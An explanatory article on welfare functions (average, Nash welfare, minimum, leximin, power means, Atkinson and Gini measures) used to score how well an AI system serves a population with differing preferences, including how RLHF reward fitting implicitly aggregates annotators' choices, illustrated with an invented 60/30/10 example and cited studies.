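# Scoring how well an AI system serves a population with aggregate welfare functions

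## What does it mean for an AI system to serve a population?

An AI system that many people use will serve some of them better than others. A welfare function combines scores for how well the system serves each person into one number for the whole population, which developers or regulators can use to compare systems. Economists devised welfare functions in the 1930s and 1940s to judge public policy. Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people want them to, began using them in the 2020s because a single language model has to answer people who disagree about what a good answer is.

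A small invented example shows the difficulty. A hundred people, in groups of 60, 30 and 10, must all share one of three systems. The table gives a score for how well each system serves each member of a group, from 0 (of no use to the person) to 10 (could hardly serve them better).

| Group | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| 30 people | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 10 people | 2 | 3 | 6 |

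Of these 100 people, 60 would choose system A, 30 would choose B and 10 would choose C. The table already gives every score exactly, so better measurement would not resolve the disagreement. To choose the best system for all 100, somebody has to decide how much a gain for one group counts against a loss for another.

A person's *utility* is a number, on a stated scale, for how well a system serves that person. The list of everyone's utilities under one system is a *utility profile*. A's profile is sixty 9s, thirty 4s and ten 2s. A *welfare function* turns a utility profile into one score for the population. For example, the mean ranks A first, while the minimum ranks C first because nobody's utility under C is below 5. A *welfare weight* is how much a function counts one person or group. A plain mean counts every person equally, so the 60 together carry three fifths of the total weight.

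The *favoured group* is a group that would have picked the same system as the welfare function. It need not be the group with the highest utility. Under B, the 60 and the 30 both score 7, but the 60 would rather have A, so if a function picks B, only the 30 are favoured. If C gave the 10 a score of 4 instead of 6, they would be the worst-served people under C, but C would still be their best option, so they would still be favoured if a function picked it. Which group is favoured also depends on which systems are available. If A were withdrawn, B would become the first choice of the 60 as well.

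### Changes that hurt nobody

A *Pareto improvement* makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, so identifying one doesn't require weighing people against each other. Lange (1942), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, expressed this by calling one list of utilities greater than another when at least one entry is greater and none is less. He also pointed out that this ordering is only partial, so for many pairs of lists neither is greater.

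None of the three systems in the table is a Pareto improvement on another. Moving from A to B, the 60 lose two points each, while the 30 gain three each and the 10 gain one each. Moving from B to C, the 60 and the 30 lose two points each, and the 10 gain three each. Moving from A to C, the 60 lose four points each, while the 30 gain one each and the 10 gain four each. A fourth system with scores of 7, 7 and 4 would be a Pareto improvement on B, so a developer could drop B without much argument, but the new system would still be neither better nor worse than A by the Pareto test.

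Most real choices resemble the one in the table. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, most changes in public policy hurt some groups for the benefit of others, so the Pareto test can seldom decide between options. There is some evidence that the same holds for AI systems. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) estimated the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared answers from language models, then calculated how each person would fare under several ways of training a model, relative to a coin toss. For a question with two possible answers, they multiplied the size of the person's preference for one answer by the model's probability of giving that answer minus one half. If the size of the preference is 2, a model that gives the preferred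 answer 80 percent of the time scores 0.6, and a model that gives it 30 percent of the time scores −0.4. Some people's average score across questions was below zero under the standard training method, and also under a method that directly maximises average welfare, so even replacing a coin toss with a trained model was not a Pareto improvement. These scores were calculated from a simple model of what people want, and nobody in the study used the resulting systems.

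A change can also help a model on some tasks and hurt it on others. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts that when OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models on human feedback, their scores fell on some standard tests, including the reading tests SQuAD and DROP. It describes this as a fact about one training recipe, not a general law. Still, a user who relied on the model for that sort of reading might have had reason to prefer the older version.

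### Where welfare functions come from

Economists had met the same obstacle by the 1930s. Lange described the traditional theory as treating a community's total welfare as the sum of its members' utilities, which let economists weigh one person's loss against another's gain. Critics replied that nobody has a procedure for comparing one person's utility with another's. Without such comparisons, economists had little beyond the Pareto test. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor proposed extending it to approve any change whose winners could compensate the losers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two standard objections: Kaldor's test can approve both a change and its reversal, and the losers are still worse off if nobody actually compensates them.

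Bergson (1938), in *A reformulation of certain aspects of welfare economics*, and Paul Samuelson, in work of 1947, took a different approach. The function now named after them, W(U₁, …, Uₙ), depends on everyone's utilities and can rank situations in which some people gain and others lose. Lange said that W came from a "social valuation" by some agency of the community, such as Congress. He called the rate at which W rises with one person's utility that person's "marginal social significance", which is a welfare weight. On this view, somebody chooses the weights and is responsible for them, and an economist could not find them in the data.

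In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are three or more options and people may rank them in any order, no method that uses only those rankings can always produce a consistent collective ranking and meet three conditions. The method must respect unanimous preferences, rank any two options only by how people rank those two, and give no single person the power to dictate the result. Arrow called a method that starts from rankings a "social welfare function", so the phrase has two senses in the literature.

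His result depends on the difference between ordinal and cardinal scores. An *ordinal* score gives only an order. If we know only that the 60 rank A over B over C, then 3, 2, 1 represents their ranking as well as 9, 7, 5 does. A *cardinal* score also gives the relative size of the steps. If 9, 7, 5 is cardinal, then the step from C to B matters as much to each of the 60 as the step from B to A, and any rescaling has to preserve that. If we use 3, 2, 1 for the 60 and leave everyone else's numbers alone, the mean puts B ahead of A, although nobody's ranking has changed. A mean of ordinal scores therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

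In 1970, Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework to allow numerical welfare scores as input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that cardinal scores alone do not remove Arrow's impossibility, because each person's scores are on a separate scale. Some comparison of welfare between people must also be meaningful. If levels of welfare can be compared, a rule can rank outcomes by how well off the worst-off person is. If gains can be compared, a rule can rank outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare. Whether anyone can make such comparisons for the users of an AI system is a hard question.

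The link to AI alignment is recent. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024) argues that developers who train models on human judgments are already combining the views of people who disagree, and should draw on social choice theory to do it. In one of the paper's examples, with 23 voters and three options, three well-known voting rules each put a different option first.

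### How people's choices reach a model

Developers rarely have anything like the table above. They usually have *pairwise preference data*, records of which of two answers or systems a person preferred. For example, an annotator sees a prompt with two answers and marks the better one. Suppose A, B and C are three answers to one prompt, and each of the 100 people compares every pair and always chooses the answer with the higher utility. In the records, A would beat B by 60 to 40, A would beat C by 60 to 40, and B would beat C by 90 to 10. The records would be the same if A's utility for the group of 60 were 7.1 instead of 9.

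The *Bradley-Terry model* turns such records into a score for each answer. It assumes that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If the first answer's score is higher by d, the chance of preferring it is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). Equal scores give an even chance, a lead of 1 gives about 73 percent, and a lead of 2 gives about 88 percent. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the chances unchanged, because the differences stay the same.

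*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, uses these scores to train a language model. Annotators first compare pairs of answers. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, on these comparisons, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula. The reward model predicts a score for any answer, including answers that no annotator has seen. Finally, the developer trains the language model to give high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty that keeps it from changing too much from the original model.

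The standard procedure pools everyone's choices and fits one score per answer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreement as noise around a shared opinion. When people want different things, the fitting step aggregates their preferences, whether or not the developer thinks of it that way. They show that in the ideal case of unlimited data and a free choice of score for every answer, this step ranks answers by their average share of the vote against the alternatives, a rule that voting theorists call the Borda count.

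On the invented records, where every pair comes up equally often, those average shares are 60 percent for A, 65 percent for B and 25 percent for C. The fitted scores are about 1.03 for A, 1.17 for B and 0 for C. B scores highest, and the fitted model puts the chance of preferring A to B at about 46 percent, even though 60 of the 100 people prefer A to B. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers first reduce the votes on each pair to the majority's choice. That step puts A on top, since A wins both of its contests. A step in data preparation that looks purely technical can therefore change the winner. The choice of annotators also matters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that a reward model trained on a non-representative group of contractors reflects an implicit aggregation rule and not the preferences of society.

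### Three uses of a welfare score

The least demanding use of a welfare function is to choose between existing systems. Only the order of the scores matters here, so two functions that always rank utility profiles the same way, such as the sum and the mean for a fixed population, will pick the same system. *When to Ask a Question* (2026), a study of when generative AI tools should ask their users for more information, uses welfare functions in this way to compare sets of facts that a tool might learn about a user. Its welfare functions have a single parameter for inequality aversion, which ranges from average utility to the utility of the worst-off person.

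Judging a change to one system also requires a baseline, and a rising average can hide losses relative to it. Suppose a developer replaces B with A. The 60 users gain 120 points between them, the 30 lose 90 and the 10 lose 10. The average goes up, but 40 of the 100 people are worse off. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) distinguishes average welfare, which weights each type of user by how common it is, from uplift, which requires every type of user to do better with the AI system than alone. Uplift is slightly stricter than a Pareto improvement, which allows some people to be no better off than before.

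A welfare score can also be used as a training target instead of a way to grade the system afterwards. This use has the most demanding data requirements, since training needs scores for behaviour that nobody has yet rated. Mistakes also have larger effects. Halpern and colleagues warn that, under strong optimisation, even a small gap between the scores of two answers can shift much of a model's output from one to the other. Wojtowicz and colleagues use a weighted sum of utilities as the target and add a floor below which nobody's utility may fall. They prove that the floor has the same effect as raising the welfare weights of the people who would otherwise end up below it.

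## How do welfare functions turn many scores into one?

Three common welfare functions are the average, Nash welfare and the minimum. Each picks a different system from the invented table.

| Welfare function | System A | System B | System C | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 6.80 | 6.60 | 5.10 | A |
| Nash welfare (geometric mean) | 6.07 | 6.43 | 5.09 | B |
| Minimum | 2 | 3 | 5 | C |

All three start from the same utilities but differ in how much weight they give to a gain for somebody whose utility is already high.

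### The weighted average

A weighted average multiplies each person's utility u by a welfare weight w and adds up the results:

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

The weights add up to 1. If all n people have the same weight, 1/n, the result is the plain mean. When everyone in a group has the same utility, we can use the group's share of the population as its weight, so system A scores 0.6 × 9 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 6.80.

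The reasoning behind equal weights is that a point of utility is worth the same whoever receives it, so only the total matters. In an example from Endriss's *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2010), the average ranks giving one person 101 and another 0 above giving both 50.

In *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) argue that equal weights are also a value judgement, using accuracy as their example. If a person gets a utility of 1 from a correct prediction and 0 from a wrong one, accuracy is average welfare with equal weights. A developer who maximises accuracy has therefore chosen a welfare function, perhaps without noticing.

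The result also depends on whether the equal weights apply to people or to groups. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, study RLHF for several parties with different preferences, where a party can be one person or a whole group. They give every party the same weight and call this a normative choice. If each of the three groups in the invented example counted as one party, the averages would be 5.00 for A, 5.67 for B and 5.33 for C. B would win instead of A, although the function is still an average.

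### Nash welfare

Nash welfare is the product of everyone's utilities. The name comes from the mathematician John Nash, whose solution to the problem of bargaining between two people maximises a similar product. For system A the product is 9⁶⁰ × 4³⁰ × 2¹⁰, which is too large to be readable, so it is easier to work with its hundredth root, the geometric mean. With a fixed population, taking the root leaves the ranking unchanged. In practice, one averages the logarithms of the utilities and then reverses the logarithm:

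W = exp(w₁ ln u₁ + w₂ ln u₂ + … + wₙ ln uₙ)

Nash welfare counts proportional gains, so doubling one person's utility exactly offsets halving another's. Moving from A to B lowers the average, because the 60 people lose more points in total than the other 40 gain. But the 60 lose 22 percent of their utility, while the 30 gain 75 percent and the 10 gain 50 percent. Weighted by group size, these changes raise the geometric mean by about 6 percent.

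In an example from Zhong and colleagues, half the population gives three options utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half gives them 0, 0.5 and 1. All three options tie with an average utility of 0.5. Their geometric means are 0, 0.5 and 0, so Nash welfare ranks the second option, the compromise, highest.

The example also shows a weakness of the product. A single zero makes the whole score zero, so two systems that each fail one person completely would tie, even if one were far better for the other 99. With negative utilities, the geometric mean may not exist. Zhong and colleagues add a constant to every reward to keep the values positive, and they note that the size of the constant can change which policy scores highest.

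Utilities close to zero also make Nash welfare hard to estimate. Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, considers two groups, one that always gets a utility of 1 and one that gets either 1 or 0. Suppose the second group gets 1 only once in 100 cases. The groups' mean utilities are then 1 and 0.01, so Nash welfare, their geometric mean, is 0.1. A random sample of 100 cases from the second group has a 37 percent chance of containing no cases with a utility of 1. The estimated Nash welfare would then be 0 instead of 0.1, while the estimated average of the two means would be off by only 0.005.

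### The minimum and leximin

Minimum welfare is the utility of the worst-off person:

W = min(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ)

It gives A a score of 2, B a score of 3 and C a score of 5. Group sizes don't affect these scores. If the group of 10 were a single person, C would still score highest by the same margin.

The minimum often produces ties. If C gave the 10 a utility of 5 instead of 6, its minimum would still be 5, although ten people would be worse off. *Leximin* breaks such ties by comparing the worst-off person under each system, then the next worst-off if they tie, and so on. Suppose a new system gave the 60 a utility of 8 and everyone else 5, so that its minimum equaled C's. The 40 lowest utilities are 5 under both systems, but the 41st is 5 under C and 8 under the new system, so leximin prefers the new system.

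A developer can use leximin to choose between systems but cannot report a leximin score for any one of them. We could number three systems in leximin order, but Endriss reports that no function can assign a number to every possible utility profile so that the numbers always match the leximin order.

### The power mean

The average, Nash welfare and the minimum all belong to one family, the *power mean*:

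M = (w₁u₁ᵖ + w₂u₂ᵖ + … + wₙuₙᵖ)^(1/p)

The power mean raises every utility to the power p, takes the weighted average, and then raises the result to the power 1/p. Setting p to 1 gives the weighted average itself. The formula doesn't work at p = 0 because 1/p is undefined, but the result approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, so Nash welfare is used for that case. As p approaches negative infinity, the result approaches the lowest utility.

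System A's score is 6.80 at p = 1, 6.07 at p = 0, 5.22 at p = −1 and 2.52 at p = −10, and it approaches 2 as p falls further. When p is negative, smaller utilities produce larger terms. At p = −1, a utility of 2 becomes 1/2 and a utility of 9 becomes 1/9. At p = −10, the term for a person at 2 is more than three million times the term for a person at 9, so the 10 worst-off people determine nearly the whole score. As p falls, the highest-scoring system changes from A to B and then to C. The next section calculates the values of p at which these changes happen.

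Inequality aversion, 1 − p, is often easier to think about than p. Economists usually write it as ε. Under a power mean, a small gain for a person with utility u counts in proportion to 1/u^ε. At ε = 0, the gain counts the same whoever receives it. At ε = 1, under system A, a small gain for one of the 10 counts 4.5 times as much as the same gain for one of the 60. At ε = 2, it counts about 20 times as much.

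The British economist Anthony Atkinson used this family in 1970 to measure income inequality, and he suggested a thought experiment for choosing ε. Someone carries money from a richer person to a poorer one in a leaky bucket, and a judge decides how much can leak out before the transfer stops being worthwhile. Creedy (2021), in *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality*, works through the case where one person has twice the income of the other. For each dollar taken from the richer person, a judge with ε = 1 would tolerate a leak of 50 cents, and a judge with ε = 0.2 a leak of about 13 cents.

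Cousins gives a mathematical argument for using this family, by proving that only power means meet all of the following conditions:

- The score rises when anyone's utility rises.
- It doesn't matter which person has which utility.
- Small changes in utility cannot abruptly reverse a ranking.
- People whom a choice does not affect have no influence on the ranking.
- Multiplying every utility by the same number multiplies the score by that number.
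- A system that gives everyone a utility of 1 has a score of 1.

If the function must also never fall after a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one, p cannot be above 1. Cousins concludes that the power mean is effectively the only reasonable family. That conclusion depends on the proof's conditions, and Endriss describes the one about unaffected people as more demanding than it looks. Leximin and the generalised Gini function, described below, each break one of the conditions, and neither is obviously unreasonable.

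### The equally distributed equivalent and the Atkinson index

A power-mean score can be read as a level of utility. If we judge by the geometric mean, system A is as good as a system that would give all 100 people a utility of 6.07. Atkinson called this level the *equally distributed equivalent*, the utility that would give the same welfare as the actual profile if everyone had it. A power mean always equals this level, because the power mean of identical numbers is that number. A sum of logarithms ranks systems in the same order as the geometric mean, but it can't be read as a level of utility.

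The *Atkinson index* measures how far the equivalent falls short of the average:

Atkinson index = 1 − (equally distributed equivalent ÷ average)

| At inequality aversion 1 | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 6.80 | 6.60 | 5.10 |
| Equally distributed equivalent | 6.07 | 6.43 | 5.09 |
| Atkinson index | 0.107 | 0.026 | 0.002 |

A's index of 0.107 means that somebody with an inequality aversion of 1 would give up as much as 10.7 percent of A's average utility to have the rest shared equally. The equivalent is therefore the average multiplied by 1 minus the index. Creedy uses this relation to put changes in the index into more familiar terms. If the index rises from 0.25 to 0.30, the average has to rise by about 7 percent for welfare to stay the same.

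The index measures only inequality, whereas the equivalent measures welfare. C has by far the lowest index of the three systems but also the lowest equivalent. A system that gave everyone a utility of 1 would have an index of 0, even though all 100 people would be worse off than under A, B or C. *Optimizing generalized Gini indices for fairness in rankings* (2022) raises the same problem with the Gini index, the best-known measure of income inequality. Because the Gini index divides by total utility, minimising it can lead to an outcome that leaves room for a Pareto improvement. A developer choosing between systems should therefore compare equivalents and use the index only to explain them.

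An Atkinson index also means little without its value of ε. At ε = 0, the index is 0 for every system, however unequal its scores. As ε increases without limit, A's index approaches 0.71.

### Weights that depend on rank

The generalised Gini function sorts the utilities from lowest to highest and gives each position a weight:

W = w₁u₍₁₎ + w₂u₍₂₎ + … + wₙu₍ₙ₎, with w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₙ ≥ 0

Here u₍₁₎ is the lowest utility, u₍₂₎ the next lowest, and so on. Equal weights give the average, and putting all the weight on the lowest utility gives the minimum. *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (2026) treats this family and the power mean as two ways to interpolate between the average and the minimum.

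The standard version uses inverse ranks. Out of 100 people, the worst-off has a weight of 100, the next has 99, and the best-off has 1. We then divide by 5,050, the sum of the weights, so that they add up to 1. Under system A, the 10 are at the bottom and carry 19 percent of the total weight, the 30 carry 45 percent and the 60 carry 36 percent. The scores come to 5.43 for A, 6.24 for B and 5.01 for C, so B wins. *Evaluating the Impact of Regulatory Policies on Social Welfare in Difference-in-Difference Settings* (2023) gives the link to the Gini index: this version of welfare equals the average multiplied by 1 minus the index. (For a population as small as 100, inverse ranks match that formula only approximately.)

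A person's weight depends on their rank under each system. The 10 carry 19 percent of the weight under A and B, where they are the worst-off, but only 1 percent under C, where they are the best-off. If their utility under A were 3.9 instead of 2, they would be almost level with the 30, but their rank weights would be the same. With the power mean, the value of a small gain depends on the person's level of utility, not on how many people are below them.

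### An average with a floor

A developer may be happy to maximise the average as long as nobody does too badly. The rule is then to maximise

w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ, subject to uᵢ ≥ f for every person i

where f is the floor. With a floor of 3, system A drops out because the 10 have a utility of only 2, and B wins with its average of 6.60. With a floor of 7 all three systems drop out, so the developer needs a further rule for that case. A floor treats a near miss and a complete failure alike. If A gave the 10 a utility of 2.9, the rule would still exclude it.

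Developers can apply a floor as a strict test of existing systems, as here, or build it into training. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that a floor in training works through the welfare weights. Rosenfeld and Xu likewise include a guaranteed minimum for everyone among the policies a planner can pursue by choosing weights.

### Properties that separate the functions

Economists compare welfare functions by the general conditions they meet. The table below covers four of them for the case where all utilities are positive and every person counts equally.

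| Welfare function | Strong Pareto | Does an equalising transfer raise the score? | Separability | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Yes | No, it makes no difference | Yes | Yes |
| Nash welfare, and any other power mean with finite p below 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Minimum | No, only weak Pareto | Sometimes | No | Yes |
| Leximin | Yes | Yes (in rank) | Yes | No |
| Generalised Gini, with positive weights that fall at every rank | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
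| Average with a floor | Only above the floor | Sometimes | Only above the floor | No |

*A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (2025) states two versions of the Pareto principle. Strong Pareto requires welfare to rise whenever someone is better off and no one is worse off. Weak Pareto requires this only when everyone is better off. The minimum fails the strong version, since C's score stayed the same when the 10 dropped from 6 to 5.

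*Anonymity* requires that swapping two people's utilities leave the score unchanged. Every function in the table meets this condition as long as each person has the same weight, but a weighted average that favours named people or groups violates it.

The *Pigou-Dalton transfer principle* concerns transfers of utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one that narrow the gap between them and leave the total unchanged. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018) requires such a transfer to raise welfare, while Endriss requires only that it not lower welfare. The average satisfies Endriss's version but not the stricter one, so two papers can disagree about whether the average satisfies "Pigou-Dalton" simply because they define the principle differently.

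To reward equalising transfers, a function that adds up a separate term for each person needs each term to rise with that person's utility, but by less and less. *Equitable preference relations on infinite utility streams* (2020) credits this general condition to Atkinson. Logarithms meet it, which is why Nash welfare rewards equalising transfers. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) studies several functions designed to balance fairness and efficiency, and finds transfers to a worse-off person that lower the functions' scores.

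Hammond equity is a more demanding condition, which *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders* (2026) defines without requiring the total to stay the same. Suppose two people have utilities of 9 and 2, and a change makes them 4 and 3. Hammond equity requires the result to be ranked at least as good as the original, although one person loses five points and the other gains one. The minimum and leximin meet this condition, but the average and Nash welfare do not, because the sum falls from 11 to 7 and the product from 18 to 12.

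*Separability* requires that if a choice leaves some people's utilities unchanged, the level of those utilities doesn't affect the ranking. Endriss shows that the minimum fails this requirement with an example in which three people have utilities of 1, 7 and 8 under one option and 1, 3 and 5 under another. The minimum is 1 for both options, so they tie. If the first person instead has 11 under both, the minimums are 7 and 3, so the first option ranks higher. The generalised Gini function also fails, because changing one person's utility can change other people's ranks and therefore their weights.

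Separability is useful in practice because a developer comparing two versions of a feature can leave out everyone who doesn't use it. But someone who thinks a person's standing relative to others matters may have good reason to reject separability.

*Continuity* requires that a very small change in utilities not reverse a clear preference. Suppose one system gives two people utilities of 5 and 10, and another gives them 5 and 6. Leximin ranks the first system higher, but if its 5 becomes 4.999, leximin ranks the second higher. With measured utilities, an error far too small for any survey to detect could therefore change the winner. Scoring by the minimum utility avoids such jumps, because the first system's score would only fall from 5 to 4.999.

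### One parameter with several names

Papers on the power-mean family use different letters for its parameter, and sometimes the same letter for different things. Cousins calls the exponent p, *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* calls it q, and Zhong and colleagues call it α. Work on the Atkinson index uses ε for inequality aversion, where ε = 1 − p.

| Welfare function | Exponent (p, q or α) | Inequality aversion (ε) |
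|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 0 |
| Nash welfare | 0 | 1 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 2 |
| Minimum | falls without limit | rises without limit |

In research on sharing the capacity of computer networks, α usually means inequality aversion rather than the exponent, so α = 1 gives Nash welfare there but the plain average in Zhong and colleagues' paper. The letters γ and ρ are also used both ways. The safest way to tell which meaning applies is to find the value that gives the plain average. The parameter is an exponent if that value is 1 and inequality aversion if it is 0.

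Some parameters can't be converted to a power-mean exponent p. One example is ρ in *(U,V)-Ordering and a Duality Theorem for Risk Aversion and Lorenz-type Orderings* (2011), which controls how steeply the weights fall with rank. Setting ρ = 2 gives the ordinary Gini index. No value of p reproduces this weighting, because rank weights and power means are different families.

An exponent p above 1 usually means the scores measure harm, such as a model's error rate for each group. Cousins calls the combined score "malfare", and the aim is to minimise it. For harms, a higher p gives more weight to the worst-off group, and as p rises without limit, the score approaches the largest harm. Cousins tested this on census data with a simple model trained to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. At p = 1, the model did poorly for small racial groups. As p rose towards 32, it generally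 became less accurate for white and Asian people and more accurate for the others, with the largest early gains for Black people and later ones for Native Americans, who were less than 1 percent of the data. Part of the improvement did not carry over to new data, because a group of about 400 people is too small to train on reliably.

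## When does the choice of function change the verdict?

In the invented table, the average, Nash welfare and the minimum each rank a different system first, so the verdict must change somewhere between them. The scores at several values of p show where.

| p | System A | System B | System C | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.80 | 6.60 | 5.10 | A |
| about 0.62 | 6.54 | 6.54 | 5.10 | A and B tie |
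| 0 | 6.07 | 6.43 | 5.09 | B |
| −1 | 5.22 | 6.18 | 5.08 | B |
| about −3.8 | 3.47 | 5.07 | 5.07 | B and C tie |
| −10 | 2.52 | 3.78 | 5.04 | C |

A scores highest when p is above about 0.62, B when p is between about −3.8 and 0.62, and C when p is below about −3.8. The corresponding thresholds for inequality aversion are 0.38 and 4.8. The favoured group is the group of 60 when A wins, the group of 30 when B wins, and the group of 10 when C wins. This group gets smaller as p falls only because the worst-off people in this example are also the fewest. If most people were badly served, a lower p would favour the majority.

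Moving from A to B takes a total of 120 points from the 60 and gives the other 40 people 100 points. B therefore scores higher once a gained point counts, on average, 1.2 times as much as a lost one. A little inequality aversion is enough, because the losses fall between 9 and 7 on the scale and the gains come lower down. Moving from B to C requires much more inequality aversion. It takes 180 points from 90 people and gives the other 10 only 30, so a gained point has to count six times as much as a lost one. The 90 are also not far above the 10 on the scale, since they drop from 7 to 5 while the 10 rise from 3 to 6.

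In Atkinson's leaky-bucket test, when one person has twice the utility of the other, a judge at the first switch would accept losing up to 23 percent of a transfer from the better-off person to the worse-off one. A judge at the second switch would accept losing up to 96 percent, and only someone who would accept a larger loss should choose C.

The switching points also depend on which systems are available. If B were withdrawn, A would win down to about p = −1.16 and C would win below that.

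### When the functions must agree

If one system is better for everyone, the average, Nash welfare and the minimum all rank it first. They also agree when the groups' utilities rise and fall together from one system to the next. If the system that best serves the 60 also best serves the 30 and the 10, it ranks first however much weight each group gets.

A weaker condition is enough for the minimum and for every power mean with p no higher than 1. Under each system, we rank people from worst off to best off and keep a running total of their utilities. If one system's total is at least as high at every rank, that system scores at least as high under all of these functions. Neither A nor B meets this condition, because the ten worst-off people have a total of 20 points under A and 30 under B, while all 100 people have 680 under A and 660 under B.

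The functions also give similar scores when a system serves everyone about equally well. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that a power mean never rises as p falls. How far it falls depends on how unequal the utilities are. Between p = 1 and p = −10, C's score hardly changes, while A's falls by more than half. If every available system served people as evenly as C, the average would usually be enough to choose between them.

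The functions are most likely to give different verdicts when groups differ widely or when a small group has very low utility. Suppose B gave the 10 a utility of 1 instead of 3. Its average would fall only from 6.60 to 6.40, but its geometric mean would fall from 6.43 to 5.76, below A's 6.07. B would then no longer win at any value of p. So a two-point error in the scores of a tenth of the population could rule out the compromise.

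### Two cases of agreement

In an early test with a language model, the choice of welfare function made no clear difference. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, built a system at DeepMind to write statements that a group of people could endorse. Participants in the United Kingdom were placed in small groups, and each wrote a short opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower the speed limit. A language model used the opinions to generate 16 candidate statements. A second model predicted how strongly each participant would agree with each candidate, based on that participant's opinion. A welfare function combined these predictions into a score for each candidate, and the system chose the candidate with the highest score.

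The researchers ran this last step with the average, Nash welfare and the minimum. Participants rated the chosen statements on a seven-point scale of agreement, and the researchers calculated all three measures from these real ratings. They expected each function to do best by its own measure, so that statements chosen using the minimum would have the highest minimum agreement, but none of the functions had this advantage. The only comparison that differed clearly from chance went in the opposite direction, with statements chosen using the average having higher minimum agreement than those chosen using the minimum.

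Bakker and colleagues suggest that choosing by the average already raised the agreement of the strongest dissenters, so the three functions favored much the same statements. Their main experiment fits this explanation, since choosing by the average beat a single unranked statement from the same model on both average and minimum agreement. The task may also have made the functions' choices more alike, because a well-worded compromise can please nearly everyone. In about half of that experiment's rounds, the group members all started on the same side.

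Errors in the predictions could also have hidden a real difference. The minimum relies on only the lowest prediction for each statement, whereas the average spreads the errors over the whole group. The researchers say only that they cannot conclude from these results that different functions lead to different behaviour.

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *GT-HARMBENCH* that three welfare functions identified the same best outcomes in 90 percent of 1,535 scenarios. In each scenario, two parties make up the whole "population", and each chooses between two actions, such as limiting or speeding up work on autonomous weapons. A language model, GPT-5.1, generated their payoffs. The three functions were the sum of the payoffs, the lower of the two, and a Nash product that measures each party's gain over its own worst outcome.

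Every disagreement came from Chicken, a game in which each side wants the other to back down but both suffer badly if neither does. Suppose each side gets 3 if both back down and −10 if neither does. If only one backs down, it gets 1 and the other gets 5. The sum is 6 whether one side or both back down, so the two outcomes tie. The minimum is higher when both back down (3 rather than 1). So is the Nash product, which multiplies the two sides' gains over −10 (13 × 13 = 169 rather than 15 × 11 = 165). Cobben and colleagues find that the sum often produces such ties, while the other two functions are highest only when both sides back down.

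This much agreement comes partly from how the games work. The two players have mirror-image positions, so neither belongs to a small group with unusual needs. When both choose the same kind of action, their payoffs have a correlation of 0.99. In four of the six types of game, both players also prefer some coordinated outcome to every uncoordinated one. The sum was therefore a reasonable choice for the benchmark's main results, but its success there is weak evidence that it would suit a product whose users want different things.

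### Similar averages, different choices

Two welfare functions can give similar results on average and still lead to different choices in individual cases. In *Balancing Act*, Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) studied a health programme in India that sends voice messages to mothers. Health workers can telephone only a few mothers each week, and a software planner decides whom to call. A manager might ask the planner to prioritise two groups, such as older mothers and mothers with low incomes. A language model writes 20 candidate scoring rules for the planner. Each rule gets two scores, one for how well it prioritises each group, and a welfare function combines them to pick a rule.

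The researchers simulated 12 pairs of requests on 15 versions of the problem, for both real and synthetic data. Choosing by the sum gave the two groups a much larger combined gain than choosing by the minimum. The two functions differed much less in the smaller of the two groups' gains. But in individual cases they often chose very different rules, and the minimum spread the benefits more evenly. Nash welfare performed much like the sum, but slightly worse. A developer who saw only the average of the smaller gains might conclude that the choice of function hardly mattered, even though it could affect which mothers got a call.

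### When a tool should ask a question

*When to Ask a Question* describes a case in which maximizing average welfare leads a tool to neglect a minority. In its model, a user has several yes-or-no preferences about a task, such as whether an email should be formal. The tool can ask about some of them and must guess the rest. There are two types of users with opposite tastes, though individuals may differ from their type. A user's utility is the number of preferences the tool gets right, minus one point for each question it asks.

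Suppose there are six preferences, 90 percent of users belong to the first type, and everyone's tastes match their type exactly. If the tool asks nothing, it guesses that everyone belongs to the first type. The majority get 6 points and the minority get 0, for an average of 5.4. Asking one question would reveal the user's type and give everyone 5 points. Asking nothing therefore scores higher on the average, even though one user in ten gets a useless answer. Asking the question scores higher under Nash welfare, the minimum, and any power mean with an inequality aversion above about 0.42.

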